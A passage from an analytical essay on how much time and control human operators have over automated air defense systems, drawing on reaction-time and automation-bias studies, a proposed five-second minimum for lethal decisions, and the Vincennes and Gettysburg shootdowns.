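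Without any human action, Aegis can launch a missile at a track that matches its doctrine statements, but Montgomery writes that the U.S. Navy does not use it that way. Crews write a stop for human approval into those statements, so in normal use no missile launches if the operator does nothing. A physical safeguard, the key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch, can also disable the ship's vertical missile launchers.

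The combat systems operators Montgomery interviewed gave two reasons for this practice. They regarded the decision to use lethal force as the commanding officer's responsibility, and they did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire by itself. Near a coast or in turbulent air, radar can show false contacts and miss real ones. Operators also did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact. This makes a veto harder to use, because a supervisor who can't predict what the software will fire on can't easily tell when to step in.

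Montgomery thinks the Navy relies too much on human approval. The paper opens with a fictional battle in the South China Sea, in which supersonic missiles hit a destroyer while its crew is still reacting. The ship has less than five seconds left when the alarm calls the crew to battle stations. The timing is plausible for a missile the crew notices late, but the story is not evidence of how often this would happen.

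The Army and the Navy made different choices with similar technology. Montgomery attributes the difference partly to Patriot's narrower mission and partly to the Navy's tradition of holding the captain responsible for everything the ship does. A mistaken launch at sea could also start an international crisis. The Red Sea officers' accounts suggest that the tradition has survived, since the captain still made the decision.

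### Guns and rocket defenses

In automatic mode, Phalanx fires without approval for each target unless the crew overrides it manually. Watts and Bode (2021) describe the sequence in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*. The search radar picks up a missile about 10 miles (16 kilometers) away, and the software starts a track and gives it a priority. A second radar locks on at 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles and keeps firing until the target is no longer a threat, then moves on to the next target or stops.

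These distances leave more time before firing than the gun's reputation suggests. A missile flying at 306 meters per second takes about 42 seconds to get from 10 miles to 2, including 16 seconds after the second radar has locked on. At 850 meters per second, it takes 15 seconds, with less than 6 after lock-on. The gun can't fire until the missile is within range, and an operator can use that time if the console shows the track early enough. By contrast, a long-range interceptor may launch as soon as the computer has a track.

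Once the gun is firing, the operator can stop only the shells it has not yet fired. A shell averaging 1,000 meters per second takes about 3 seconds to travel 2 miles. Goalkeeper, a similar Dutch gun, fires 4,200 rounds a minute, so it fires another 35 shells if the operator stops it half a second late.

Newer versions of Phalanx also have control stations where operators can watch a target on video and identify it before firing. Raytheon, the manufacturer, says the stations are for helicopters and fast boats at sea and for confirming threats on land. The operator thus gets better information mainly about slower targets. Human control didn't prevent an accident in 1996, when a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. The Phalanx was in manual mode, and the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early.

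The U.S. military also uses a land version, Centurion, against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It was in Iraq by 2005, where it defended places such as Baghdad's Green Zone. Without air resistance, a mortar round fired at 200 meters per second and an angle of 45 degrees would stay in the air for 29 seconds and land about 4 kilometers away. A gun beside the target with a range of 2 kilometers couldn't reach the round until about 16 seconds after it was fired. Subtracting 8 seconds for processing leaves a person about 8 seconds before the round comes within range. A person is unlikely to mistake a falling mortar round for an airliner for long, so the most useful check in that time is probably whether a friendly helicopter is in the line of fire.

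Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets and artillery, calculates where each rocket will land and recommends a shot only if people or facilities are in danger. Watts and Bode found conflicting descriptions of the operator's role after that. The U.S. Department of Defense said in 2020 that the system always has a person in the loop, while some analysts called it fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets. Early in its development, an Israeli official said it was meant to support both modes. If so, whether it fires when the operator does nothing depends on the mode.

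Even the approval may take only seconds. In March 2018, Iron Dome fired several interceptors at heavy machine-gun fire from Gaza. General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defenses, said the bullets had looked like a ballistic missile heading for the community of Zikim. He blamed "system over-sensitivity" and added that "we had five seconds to decide". The crew seems to have had little information beyond the computer's mistaken picture. Firing wasted expensive missiles, but holding fire would have been disastrous if the threat had been real.

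A veto also cannot correct a mistaken decision not to fire. If Iron Dome's software wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in an empty field, it plans no shot for the operator to stop. The operator would have to notice the error without an alarm and order a shot.

### When the shot is too fast, or the human starts it

Active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy, defend tanks and other vehicles against anti-tank rockets and missiles. A radar on the vehicle detects the incoming weapon, and a computer fires fragments or a small projectile to destroy it just before it hits. A rocket launched from 100 meters away at 300 meters per second arrives in a third of a second. In that time a person could at best react to a signal without judging anything, and the computer needs that time to stop the rocket. A guided missile launched from 2 kilometers away takes longer to arrive, but a system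 that waited for the crew to decide would fail against the rocket.

The crew cannot veto individual shots. They can only turn the system off beforehand, for example when fragments might hit soldiers walking beside the vehicle.

AI assistance in weapons against small drones doesn't necessarily reduce human control. In 2025 the U.S. Army ordered SMASH, a computerized rifle sight made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter. The soldier selects a drone in the sight, and image-processing software tracks it. The soldier then holds the trigger, and the sight releases the shot when the rifle is aimed to hit the drone. If the soldier does nothing, the rifle doesn't fire, and letting go of the trigger cancels a shot that the sight hasn't yet released.

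Rapier, an older British missile system, required even more continuous involvement when the operator used its optical sight. The operator kept the target in the crosshairs with a joystick while a computer steered the missile into that line of sight. An operator who changed their mind could presumably spoil the shot by moving the crosshairs away. Guiding a missile this way by accident is much harder than accidentally pressing an "approve" button, but the method ties one person to one target and would be ineffective against a large swarm.

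Russia seems to have used AI to remove a human step from its air defense. Russian media reported in 2018 that new software would let air defense units respond without first waiting for analysis at a command post, and in 2020 that frontline Pantsirs, vehicles that carry both guns and missiles, had received it. Watts and Bode could find no full technical description of the software, so it is unclear whether the vehicle's own crew still approves each shot.

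| System and setting | What starts an engagement | What the operator sees | If the operator does nothing | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | An operator approves a target | A labeled track | No shot | The crew can abort |
| Patriot, automatic | The software classifies a track as a target it may engage | A labeled track | Patriot fires | The crew can abort |
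| Aegis, usual U.S. practice | A track matches a pre-set rule and a person approves | Tracks on several consoles | No shot | Depends on the missile |
| Phalanx, automatic | A threatening track comes within range | A track, with video on newer versions | The gun fires | The crew can stop the gun, but not shells in the air |
| Iron Dome | A rocket is heading for people or facilities | A recommended shot | Depends on the mode | Not reported |
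| Vehicle active protection | A rocket or missile is about to hit | Nothing useful in time | The system fires | Nobody can stop it |
| SMASH rifle sight | A soldier selects a drone and holds the trigger | The drone itself | No shot | Nobody can stop the bullet |

### The catalogue of 28 systems

*Meaning-less Human Control* is based on Watts and Bode's catalogue, which covers 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend a wider area and six that defend against ballistic missiles. At least 60 countries have operated one or more of them. Watts and Bode chose systems from the main developers of autonomous weapons, including some that had shot down airliners and some that campaigners regarded as unproblematic. They left out active protection systems to keep the study focused, but called them a promising subject for further research.

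For each system, they recorded its history, targets, upgrades and automated functions. They also looked for two rough measures of how much control its operators have: the time between detecting a target and engaging it in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can track or engage at once.

| System | Reported response time | Reported capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russia) | 4–6 s | Tracks 20, engages 4 |
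| Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | 5–6 s | Tracks 30, engages 4 |
| Crotale (France) | 6 s | Tracks 8 |
| S-400 (Russia) | 9–10 s | Engages 36 |
| Buk-M2 (Russia) | 10–12 s | Engages 24 |
| HQ-9 (China) | About 15 s | Tracks 100 |

Bode and Watts found no response time for Phalanx, Patriot or Iron Dome. The figures they found come from manufacturers, governments, journalists, think tanks and other databases, and some of these sources have reasons to exaggerate. "Autonomous" in a brochure may mean only that a battery can work without the rest of its network. The rules of engagement are also mostly secret, and a system that can fire by itself may seldom have permission to do so. Bode and Watts describe their entries as "more indicative rather than as definite".

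A system's response time measures how quickly the machine can act, and the operator may have longer to decide. Phalanx has to wait for a distant missile to come closer, and a crew can make Patriot wait for approval. The roughly six seconds that many short-range systems take are better understood as the worst case for a system that fires as soon as it can. If a target appears suddenly within range, it is fair to ask whether anyone can meaningfully deliberate, and if necessary abort, in that time.

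Bode and Watts also conclude that successive software upgrades have tended to reduce human control in some targeting decisions. A single response time for each system can't show a trend, so their conclusion depends on the upgrade histories, which are mixed. New algorithms helped Goalkeeper detect and switch between targets faster, but Crotale gained an infrared camera that can show an operator whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The camera gives the operator better information for deciding whether to veto, but doesn't give them more time to decide.

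### Stopping one shot or switching off the mode

Bode and Watts quote a 2014 parliamentary answer in which Lord Astor of Hever, writing for the British Ministry of Defence, said that a human has to authorize weapons release even with Phalanx. He may have meant that British crews approve each target, or that someone has to turn on automatic mode, which would not involve a human decision about a particular target.

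Vetoes differ in how much they stop. A shot veto stops one engagement while the rest continue. A mode veto removes the system's permission to fire on its own, for instance by switching Patriot to semi-automatic. Turning the key on Aegis goes further and disables the launchers. To use a shot veto, the operator has to find the faulty track and act in time. To use a mode veto, the operator only needs to suspect that something is wrong, for example because a burst of tracks appears and vanishes, and one action covers every track. A mode veto may not stop missiles already in the air.

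When a single target leaves a minute to spare, like the subsonic missile in the earlier example, an operator can use either kind of veto and could probably approve the shot instead. With 14 seconds, an operator can still use a shot veto if they are already watching the right track. With five seconds, a shot veto probably works only if a clear warning prompts the operator. With less than one second, only the mode veto is possible, and someone has to use it before the attack or after the first wrong shot.

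A saturation attack can eliminate the shot veto even when each object is slow, because the operator never reaches most of the tracks. The mode veto still works, but a crew that used it to switch to individual approval at the start of the earlier 24-track attack would leave half the attackers unopposed.

Crews can limit this drawback by restricting automatic fire for only one category of target. The U.S. Army (2020) allows different weapons control statuses at once for different weapons, threats and parts of the airspace. Under its manual, soldiers with Stinger missiles might, for example, be under weapons tight for helicopters but weapons free for small, slow drones. Aegis crews can do something similar by writing a doctrine statement that covers only some tracks. Setting up such a restriction takes longer than pressing a button, so crews mostly have to do it before the attack. Some people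 argue that humans should exercise their judgment then anyway.

Whoever switches off an automatic mode also has to remember to switch it back on. Disabling automatic fire after a false alarm may make nearby friendly aircraft safer, but if the next attack is real and fast, the system will need an approval that the crew has no time to give.

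## What a person can perceive, judge and stop in a few seconds

An operator with a 14-second veto window has to look at the track, work out what is wrong with it and press the button within that time. Pressing the button takes by far the least time. Psychologists have timed all three steps, though mostly in laboratories and driving simulators rather than at radar consoles.

### Reacting and stopping

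A young adult who presses one button in response to one tone needs about 0.2 seconds, which psychologists call simple reaction time. If different signals call for different buttons, the response takes longer. Hick's law, a standard approximation, gives

choice reaction time = simple reaction time + b × log₂(number of equally likely signals)

where b is roughly 0.15 seconds for someone with little practice. With two signals the response takes about 0.35 seconds, and with 24 about 0.9. Long practice makes b smaller. So even a choice among 24 alternatives can take less than a second, as long as the operator already knows which button goes with which signal.

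That is the drilled motor response, and no veto can be faster.

When a system needs approval to fire, the operator may have to cancel their own movement, for example if a friendly IFF reply appears while their finger is already moving to press "approve". The stop-signal task measures how late a person can still hold back. Participants press a left or right button as fast as they can when an arrow appears, but on about a quarter of the trials a tone follows the arrow, and they must not press. The later the tone, the more often they fail. If someone normally presses 0.45 seconds after the arrow and stops half the time when the tone comes at 0.23 seconds, then stopping takes them about 0.22 seconds. Healthy young adults typically need between 0.2 and 0.25 seconds. An operator who sees a reason to stop less than a fifth of a second before pressing will therefore usually press anyway.

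Stop-signal reaction time, which measures how quickly a person can cancel a movement, applies to an operator who is about to approve a shot, and more loosely to a soldier who lets go of the trigger on a SMASH rifle sight. Choice reaction time is a better guide for an operator on the loop, who has to start a movement to stop a system that will otherwise fire. Both measurements assume an unmistakable signal that means "stop". When an aircraft is wrongly labeled, there is no such signal, and the operator has to find the reason to stop in the information on the display.

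### Reading a display and regaining the picture

Experts can see a lot at a glance. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites an experiment in which radiologists looked at X-rays for a quarter of a second. They found 70 percent of the obvious cancers and 30 percent of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98 percent of the obvious cancers and 74 percent of the subtle ones. The short look reduced detection much more for the subtle cancers, and the signs that software has misclassified an object may well be subtle too.

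Operators get much of the information they need from numbers displayed beside the track. The eye normally rests for at least 0.2 seconds on each thing it reads. Reading eight values, such as speed, altitude, course and IFF reply, would therefore take close to 2 seconds, including the eye movements between them but not the time to think about them.

Few experiments have measured how long people need to understand a moving scene after looking away from it, and most of those come from research on automated cars. When such a car cannot handle a situation, it sounds a warning, and the driver, who may have been reading, has to take over. In one simulator study that Lu and colleagues describe, drivers looked up after half a second, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3. In urgent situations, drivers in other simulators took over in about one second on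 average, but a driver can take the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane.

Lu and colleagues studied how that knowledge builds up by showing 34 people animated clips of a three-lane highway from the driver's seat. Each clip showed four or six other cars and lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. When the screen went black, the participants placed the cars on a map of the road and marked whether each was going faster than their own car, slower or at the same speed.

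| What the participants reproduced | When longer clips stopped helping measurably |
| --- | --- |
| Which lane the cars were in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| Whether they were faster or slower | Still improving at 20 s |

People could tell roughly what was around them in a few seconds, but needed far longer to tell how it was moving. Speed matters most for full situation awareness, because nobody can predict what will happen next without knowing how fast things are moving. Lu and colleagues declined to recommend a general warning time because the time needed depended so strongly on how complicated the traffic was. They also thought their figures might be too low for real driving, because the participants were alert, had nothing else to do and knew that a memory test was coming.

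Simulator studies that measured drivers' actions rather than their memory suggest somewhat longer times than three seconds. In one that Lu and colleagues summarize, few drivers got safely past a hazard with 2 seconds' warning, while drivers with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, one that had not yet shown itself, such as a pedestrian who might step out. The drivers needed at least 8 seconds to notice it as reliably as they did when they had been driving all along.

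A later experiment better shows how good a quick decision can be. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) showed 32 people similar clips, some with a stationary car blocking the lane ahead, and asked them to choose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing. After clips of 3 to 9 seconds, they were right about 95 percent of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80 percent when there was one. Seeing more than 3 seconds helped little, perhaps because the cars blocking the escape routes were only recognizable as obstacles near the end. After one second, decisions were poor with or without a hazard.

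Those figures don't include the time spent deciding. After the clip stopped, participants took another 2 seconds on average to choose, so the whole process took at least 5 seconds.

The hazard also narrowed people's attention. At the end of the one-second clips, 48 percent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if the road ahead was clear, but only 10 percent if a car was standing in it. A flashing alarm on one track might similarly narrow the attention of an operator who must also monitor a friendly aircraft. Even among participants who correctly swerved right, 31 percent left out the car in the left lane when they later filled in a map of the traffic. They may have forgotten it while filling in the map, or chosen well without being able to explain why.

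### How far a highway resembles a radar console

Like the driver, the air defense operator comes back to a moving scene after doing little, and has seconds to find the one object that matters. But the operator has some advantages. A console displays a track's speed as a number, so the operator doesn't have to watch the track for 20 seconds to estimate its speed. An operator in the middle of an attack has usually been following the air picture for a while, whereas the drivers started from nothing. The operator also only has to press a button, not steer a car through traffic.

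In other ways the console operator's task is harder. People have years of practice at seeing cars and recognize one on sight, while a radar track is a symbol whose meaning depends on the software's label. The drivers also never had to decide whether a vehicle was friendly or hostile. A saturation attack also involves many more objects. Lu and colleagues chose four and six cars partly because earlier experiments had found that people can follow about five moving objects at once. The 24-track attack has nearly five times that many.

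An even bigger difference is that a car alerts the driver to take over when its software detects that it can't cope. When air defense software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, it detects no problem and displays the wrong track in the same way as the right ones. The operator has to notice the problem before starting to solve it. The latent hazards in Samuel and colleagues' study come closest to this, so their 8 seconds are a better guide for air defense than the 3 seconds in which a driver can take in the lanes.

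An operator needs roughly half a second to look at a doubtful track, 2 seconds to read eight values, and 2 more to choose and respond. The total, 4.5 seconds, is close to the 5 seconds of review assumed for the 24-track attack. That would be enough time to notice that a "missile" is flying at the speed of an airliner, but not to compare the track with its neighbors or ask anyone about it. An operator with 14 seconds of slack would have about 9 left for such checks. The estimate assumes that the operator is paying attention when the track appears, and a practiced operator can overlap the looking, reading and choosing.

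### Staying alert until the minute comes

General Vane asked how to keep bored Patriot crews vigilant. Psychologists have studied this kind of problem since the Second World War, when British radar operators missed more submarines toward the end of a watch. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. This drop in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

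Mackworth's volunteers had to detect about a dozen double jumps every half hour. A missile crew may go months without seeing a single track that it ought to veto, so the laboratory figures are probably optimistic for missile crews. The crew doesn't have to detect the attack, though, because the software does that and can sound an alarm. The alarm alerts the crew to the missiles but doesn't help it pick out the friendly aircraft among them.

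Psychologists disagree about why people miss more signals as time goes on. One explanation is that a dull task lets the mind wander, and another is that sustained attention is tiring and uses up a limited capacity. Part of the effect also seems to come from people learning that signals are rare and wanting stronger evidence before they report one. The answer to Vane's question depends on the explanation. A commander should give the crew more to do if the problem is boredom, but should shorten the shifts if it is fatigue, because more work would make fatigue worse.

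Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, list long stable periods, monotony, fatigue and boredom among the causes of complacency, and recommend simulated events and regular practice with critical events. For a missile crew, that could mean inserting fake tracks into a quiet watch, some of them mislabeled, so that a veto is occasionally the right answer. This would require a very reliable way to keep the fake tracks from triggering real launches.

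An alert operator is more likely to start looking at once, which may save a few seconds. Reading the track and choosing what to do would still take about as long, so the last minute would be no less hectic.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An alert operator may still accept a wrong label. Automation bias can lead people to miss something because the machine gave no alert, or to follow its bad advice, for example by approving a shot at a friendly aircraft. Researchers call the opposite tendency algorithm aversion: people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. This could lead an operator to stop a shot at a real missile.

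The best recent test with military participants used aircraft recognition. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the wings and tail, and practiced five times without a time limit. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could keep or change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still being tested.

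The cadets changed their answers much less often than the civilians. The paper's overall rates are inconsistent (14 percent for cadets and 23 for civilians in its summary statistics, 6.5 and 11.6 in its main comparison), but in both cases the cadets switched about 60 percent as often. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets. They switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent compared with 4.6), while the civilians switched at about the same rate either way. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the civilians followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of 1,592 trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to such errors and trusted the AI more appropriately. They suspect military education is part of the reason but do not claim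 to have proved it.

A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, about what they would have got by guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets may have resisted bad advice mainly because they could do the task. That would be encouraging for air defense crews, who can learn theirs too.

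The experiment also made human judgment easier than a radar console does, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an operator usually sees the software's label as soon as the track appears. The main comparison is between cadets and civilians, so it doesn't show the effect of cutting the time from 10 seconds to 7.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of time pressure on medical experts. In the study, 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates beside the images. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it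 did make them larger, because hurried pathologists moved further toward the AI's estimate.

A veto is a yes-or-no decision, so an operator can't be slightly more wrong, as a pathologist can. The extra pull toward the machine's answer might cause more wrong decisions at a console, or it might be too weak to change any. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less, so the common claim that shorter deadlines always increase automation bias is too strong. More experienced and more self-confident pathologists relied on the AI less, which fits the cadets' results.

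Knowing that a machine is unreliable may not help much when decisions are quick. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, put 24 volunteers, mostly researchers and students, in a simulated infantry position where they had to shoot enemies and spare friends. A handheld map marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. When the dots lagged 10 seconds behind the soldiers' positions, the volunteers still shot more than 90 percent of the enemies, but they shot many more friends. After Bryant and Smith told them about the lag, the volunteers kept shooting friends at about the same rate. Presumably they saw a figure with no dot and took it for an enemy. Once the dots were up to date again, the errors fell back to the original level, so fatigue was not the cause.

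Training operators to distrust the software can also lead them to block correct engagements. Suppose that one planned engagement in 200 is aimed at a friendly aircraft, and that an operator does about as well as the participants in the 2020 highway experiment, catching 80 percent of the mistakes and wrongly objecting to 5 percent of the sound engagements. In 1,000 engagements, the operator stops four of the five mistaken shots and about 50 correct ones, so fewer than one veto in ten is right. Stopping the four mistaken shots is worth that if the 50 targets are cheap drones heading for a field, but if they are ballistic missiles, the result is a disaster. An operator who learns from experience that vetoes are usually wrong will use them less, and it would be unfair to call all of that bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation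 was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Approval or veto

Cowen and Williams prefer approval, which they call "management by consent", to veto, or "management by exception". They argue that an operator who has to act stays engaged, and they accept veto only where there is almost no time. Their argument rests on experience rather than an experiment, but other research gives it some support. According to Kahn and colleagues, people consistently blame others less for harm through inaction than for equal harm through action. An operator would therefore probably be blamed less for failing to veto a shot at an airliner than for approving it, and that difference is likely to affect how carefully operators look.

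The aircraft and pathology experiments can't show how large the effect is, because their participants had to give an answer each time. A direct test would show the same tracks to two groups of operators, ask one group to approve each shot and the other to object, and count the mistaken shots and the missed attackers. The test would need time limits, because an approval rule could easily look better with 30 seconds for each track and much worse with 3, when many operators would fail to answer.

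### A proposed minimum of five seconds

Some campaigners want the law to guarantee a minimum time for judgment. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, written by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik and published in 2026 by the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Viteznik imagines an officer on a destroyer whose AI system is 94 percent confident that a fast boat is attacking. The officer has time to read the number and approve the strike, but not to ask what else the boat might be doing.

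Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in a longer policy paper that commanders would have to notify Congress. The rule would not apply to vehicle active protection systems, to defenses against rockets, artillery and mortars, or to "other inbound intercepts". The group's president, Brad Carson, also signed a letter urging Congress to include safeguards for AI-enabled autonomous weapons in its annual defense bill (described in the group's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*).

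The group derives the 5-second figure from two limits. Below about 3 seconds, it argues, people cannot form even minimal situation awareness, and after about 7 seconds more time brings little improvement. Waiting 10 seconds or more would start to make identification worse.

Lu and colleagues' 2017 experiment, the source of the lower limit, doesn't establish it. They tested clips of 1 and 3 seconds but nothing in between, and participants' performance improved gradually, without a threshold at 3. The 7-second figure is accurate for counting cars, but participants needed up to 12 seconds to judge positions and 20 or more to judge speeds. The upper limit is based on a misreading of Bryant and Smith's experiment, in which 10 seconds was the age of the data on the map, not time that anyone spent waiting or thinking. Bryant and Smith called the figure "somewhat arbitrary". An operator who watches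 a live track for 10 seconds has newer and better information at the end.

Other takeover studies give better support for a five-second minimum than the studies the group relies on. Drivers with 5 seconds' warning did much better than drivers with 2, and participants in the 2020 experiment chose fairly well with 3 seconds to look and 2 to decide. Five seconds is therefore a defensible minimum for noticing an obvious problem, but the 8 seconds that drivers needed would be safer for a hidden one.

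The proposal's main example is also evidence against a five-second minimum. A Patriot operator reportedly had less than 10 seconds before the battery hit a British Tornado jet in 2003, and the policy paper concludes that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless in so short a time. If that was too little time, five seconds can't be enough. Viteznik partly accepts this, writing that the minimum "doesn't fix that problem, but it can make a fix possible". The paper also treats time as only one condition, alongside training, a display that shows why the machine made its recommendation, and commanders who expect operators to question it.

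The exclusion for inbound munitions is a larger problem. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the operator's display showed an inbound missile and the five-second rule would not have applied. Lawmakers could limit the exclusion to real munitions, but nobody at the console knows which tracks are real munitions. The Army's rule on automatic mode has the same weakness.

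The proposal excludes inbound intercepts, which is an implicit admission that a fixed minimum doesn't work for most engagements in which operators have only seconds. The remaining engagements are mainly attacks on people, vehicles and ships, where operators often have time to spare, so five seconds is a strangely low minimum. A boat at 40 knots covers about 100 meters in five seconds and 1.2 kilometers in a minute. If it is still 10 kilometers away, the destroyer's officer could use the full minute to find out what the other 6 percent contains.

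The rule could instead depend on how much time the crew has. A gun crew with 3 seconds to stop a jet-powered drone would stay exempt because it has too little time to delay the shot. A crew with 14 seconds to stop a missile would get at least five seconds before launch. As with the warship, that delay would give up the chance of a second shot. A legislator might reasonably reject the delay over the open sea but require it near an airport. The software already estimates when each object will arrive, so it could apply the rule automatically, although an error in the object's estimated speed would also give the operator the wrong amount of time.

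## Cases in which crews had minutes or seconds to decide

### Four minutes on the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had about four minutes to decide, nearly 50 times the proposed minimum of five seconds. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Rogers, decided to fire.

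Bode and Watts reconstruct the decision from the Pentagon's investigation report and later studies. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter heading straight for them at about 450 knots, and radioed several warnings. The airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring the channels they used, and the crew treated the lack of a reply as a further sign of hostility. At 10:51 Rogers decided to fire.

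The crew's worst mistake was telling Rogers that the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. A change of track number seems to explain part of this mistake. Aegis had first labeled the airliner 4474, then automatically switched it to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was using. The number 4474 went to a Navy jet landing on a carrier. Rogers didn't know about the switch, and anyone who looked up the old number would have read the altitude of the descending jet.

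The officer in charge of air defense could have caught the error by looking at the display, which showed the airliner ascending, but didn't check. The crew had time to read the altitude hundreds of times. The investigators nevertheless wrote that "the compression of time" had given Rogers an extremely short window. They have a point, because a captain in the middle of a gunfight can't focus on one aircraft for four minutes. They also listed combat stress as a likely cause and found that Aegis had "performed as designed", since it could not tell one type of aircraft from another and left that to human judgment. This seems too lenient an assessment of the software. If a system can give an airliner's track number to a landing jet without the captain noticing, the design is part of the problem. The Navy did change the displays after a long research project.

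The Sides received the same radar data over a data link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The frigate's electronics specialists recognized the airliner's commercial transponder code at almost the same moment as the Vincennes launched its missiles. One more minute might have saved the airliner if someone had told the Vincennes. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because his ship was fighting the gunboats and the aircraft seemed to be heading for it.

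Rogers was also working under rules that the Navy had loosened after an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987. The Stark's crew had observed the jet for an hour, and the captain decided not to engage it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Commanders then gave captains much more freedom to fire first. Admiral William Crowe, the country's senior military officer at the time, later told Congress that captains who genuinely believed they were under threat were expected "to act aggressively".

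### The Gettysburg's cease-fire that came too late

The crew of another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024. The best public account is the Navy's 152-page investigation, which Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes at length.

The Gettysburg ran air defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships around it. That evening the group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, who responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Late that night, several Super Hornets were still returning to the carrier, but people aboard the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew had labeled two of the jets "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. by the investigators' clock, the ship fired two missiles. The two people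 in one jet ejected just before it was hit. The other missile passed within one or two plane lengths of its target. The crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

The shots were the captain's decision, as they normally are on Aegis ships. The captain had a poor picture to decide from. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists what had gone wrong with it:

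- Link 16, the data link on which ships and aircraft share their positions, kept failing and had been down for about three hours that evening.
- The ship's IFF equipment had intermittent faults, and the people on watch didn't know that it wasn't working.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
- The radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble too.

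An operator who believes the IFF equipment works will read a missing reply as evidence that the aircraft is hostile, as the Vincennes crew did with the unanswered radio calls. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, but they put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Washington Times (2025) quotes their finding that "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft were friendly. Speed may have been one of them, since a jet slowing to land on a carrier usually flies less than half as fast as a subsonic cruise missile.

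Several people besides the captain could have stopped the shots. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary, claims that one operator on the Gettysburg had correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and the report got stuck in the computer system. This detail needs confirmation from a stronger source, but it fits the official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), which blames a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that nobody contradicted the captain firmly enough. The summary also blames a lack of joint training. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group.

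At 11:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer running the battle watch gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off the engagement. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard, so other people may have tried to stop it. People who knew something was wrong couldn't get the person with authority to act, and human reaction time had very little to do with the delay.

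The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting software problems in Aegis. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up across the fleet. Other crews had presumably been fighting with the same fault, and most of them did not shoot down friendly aircraft.

### Ten seconds or less

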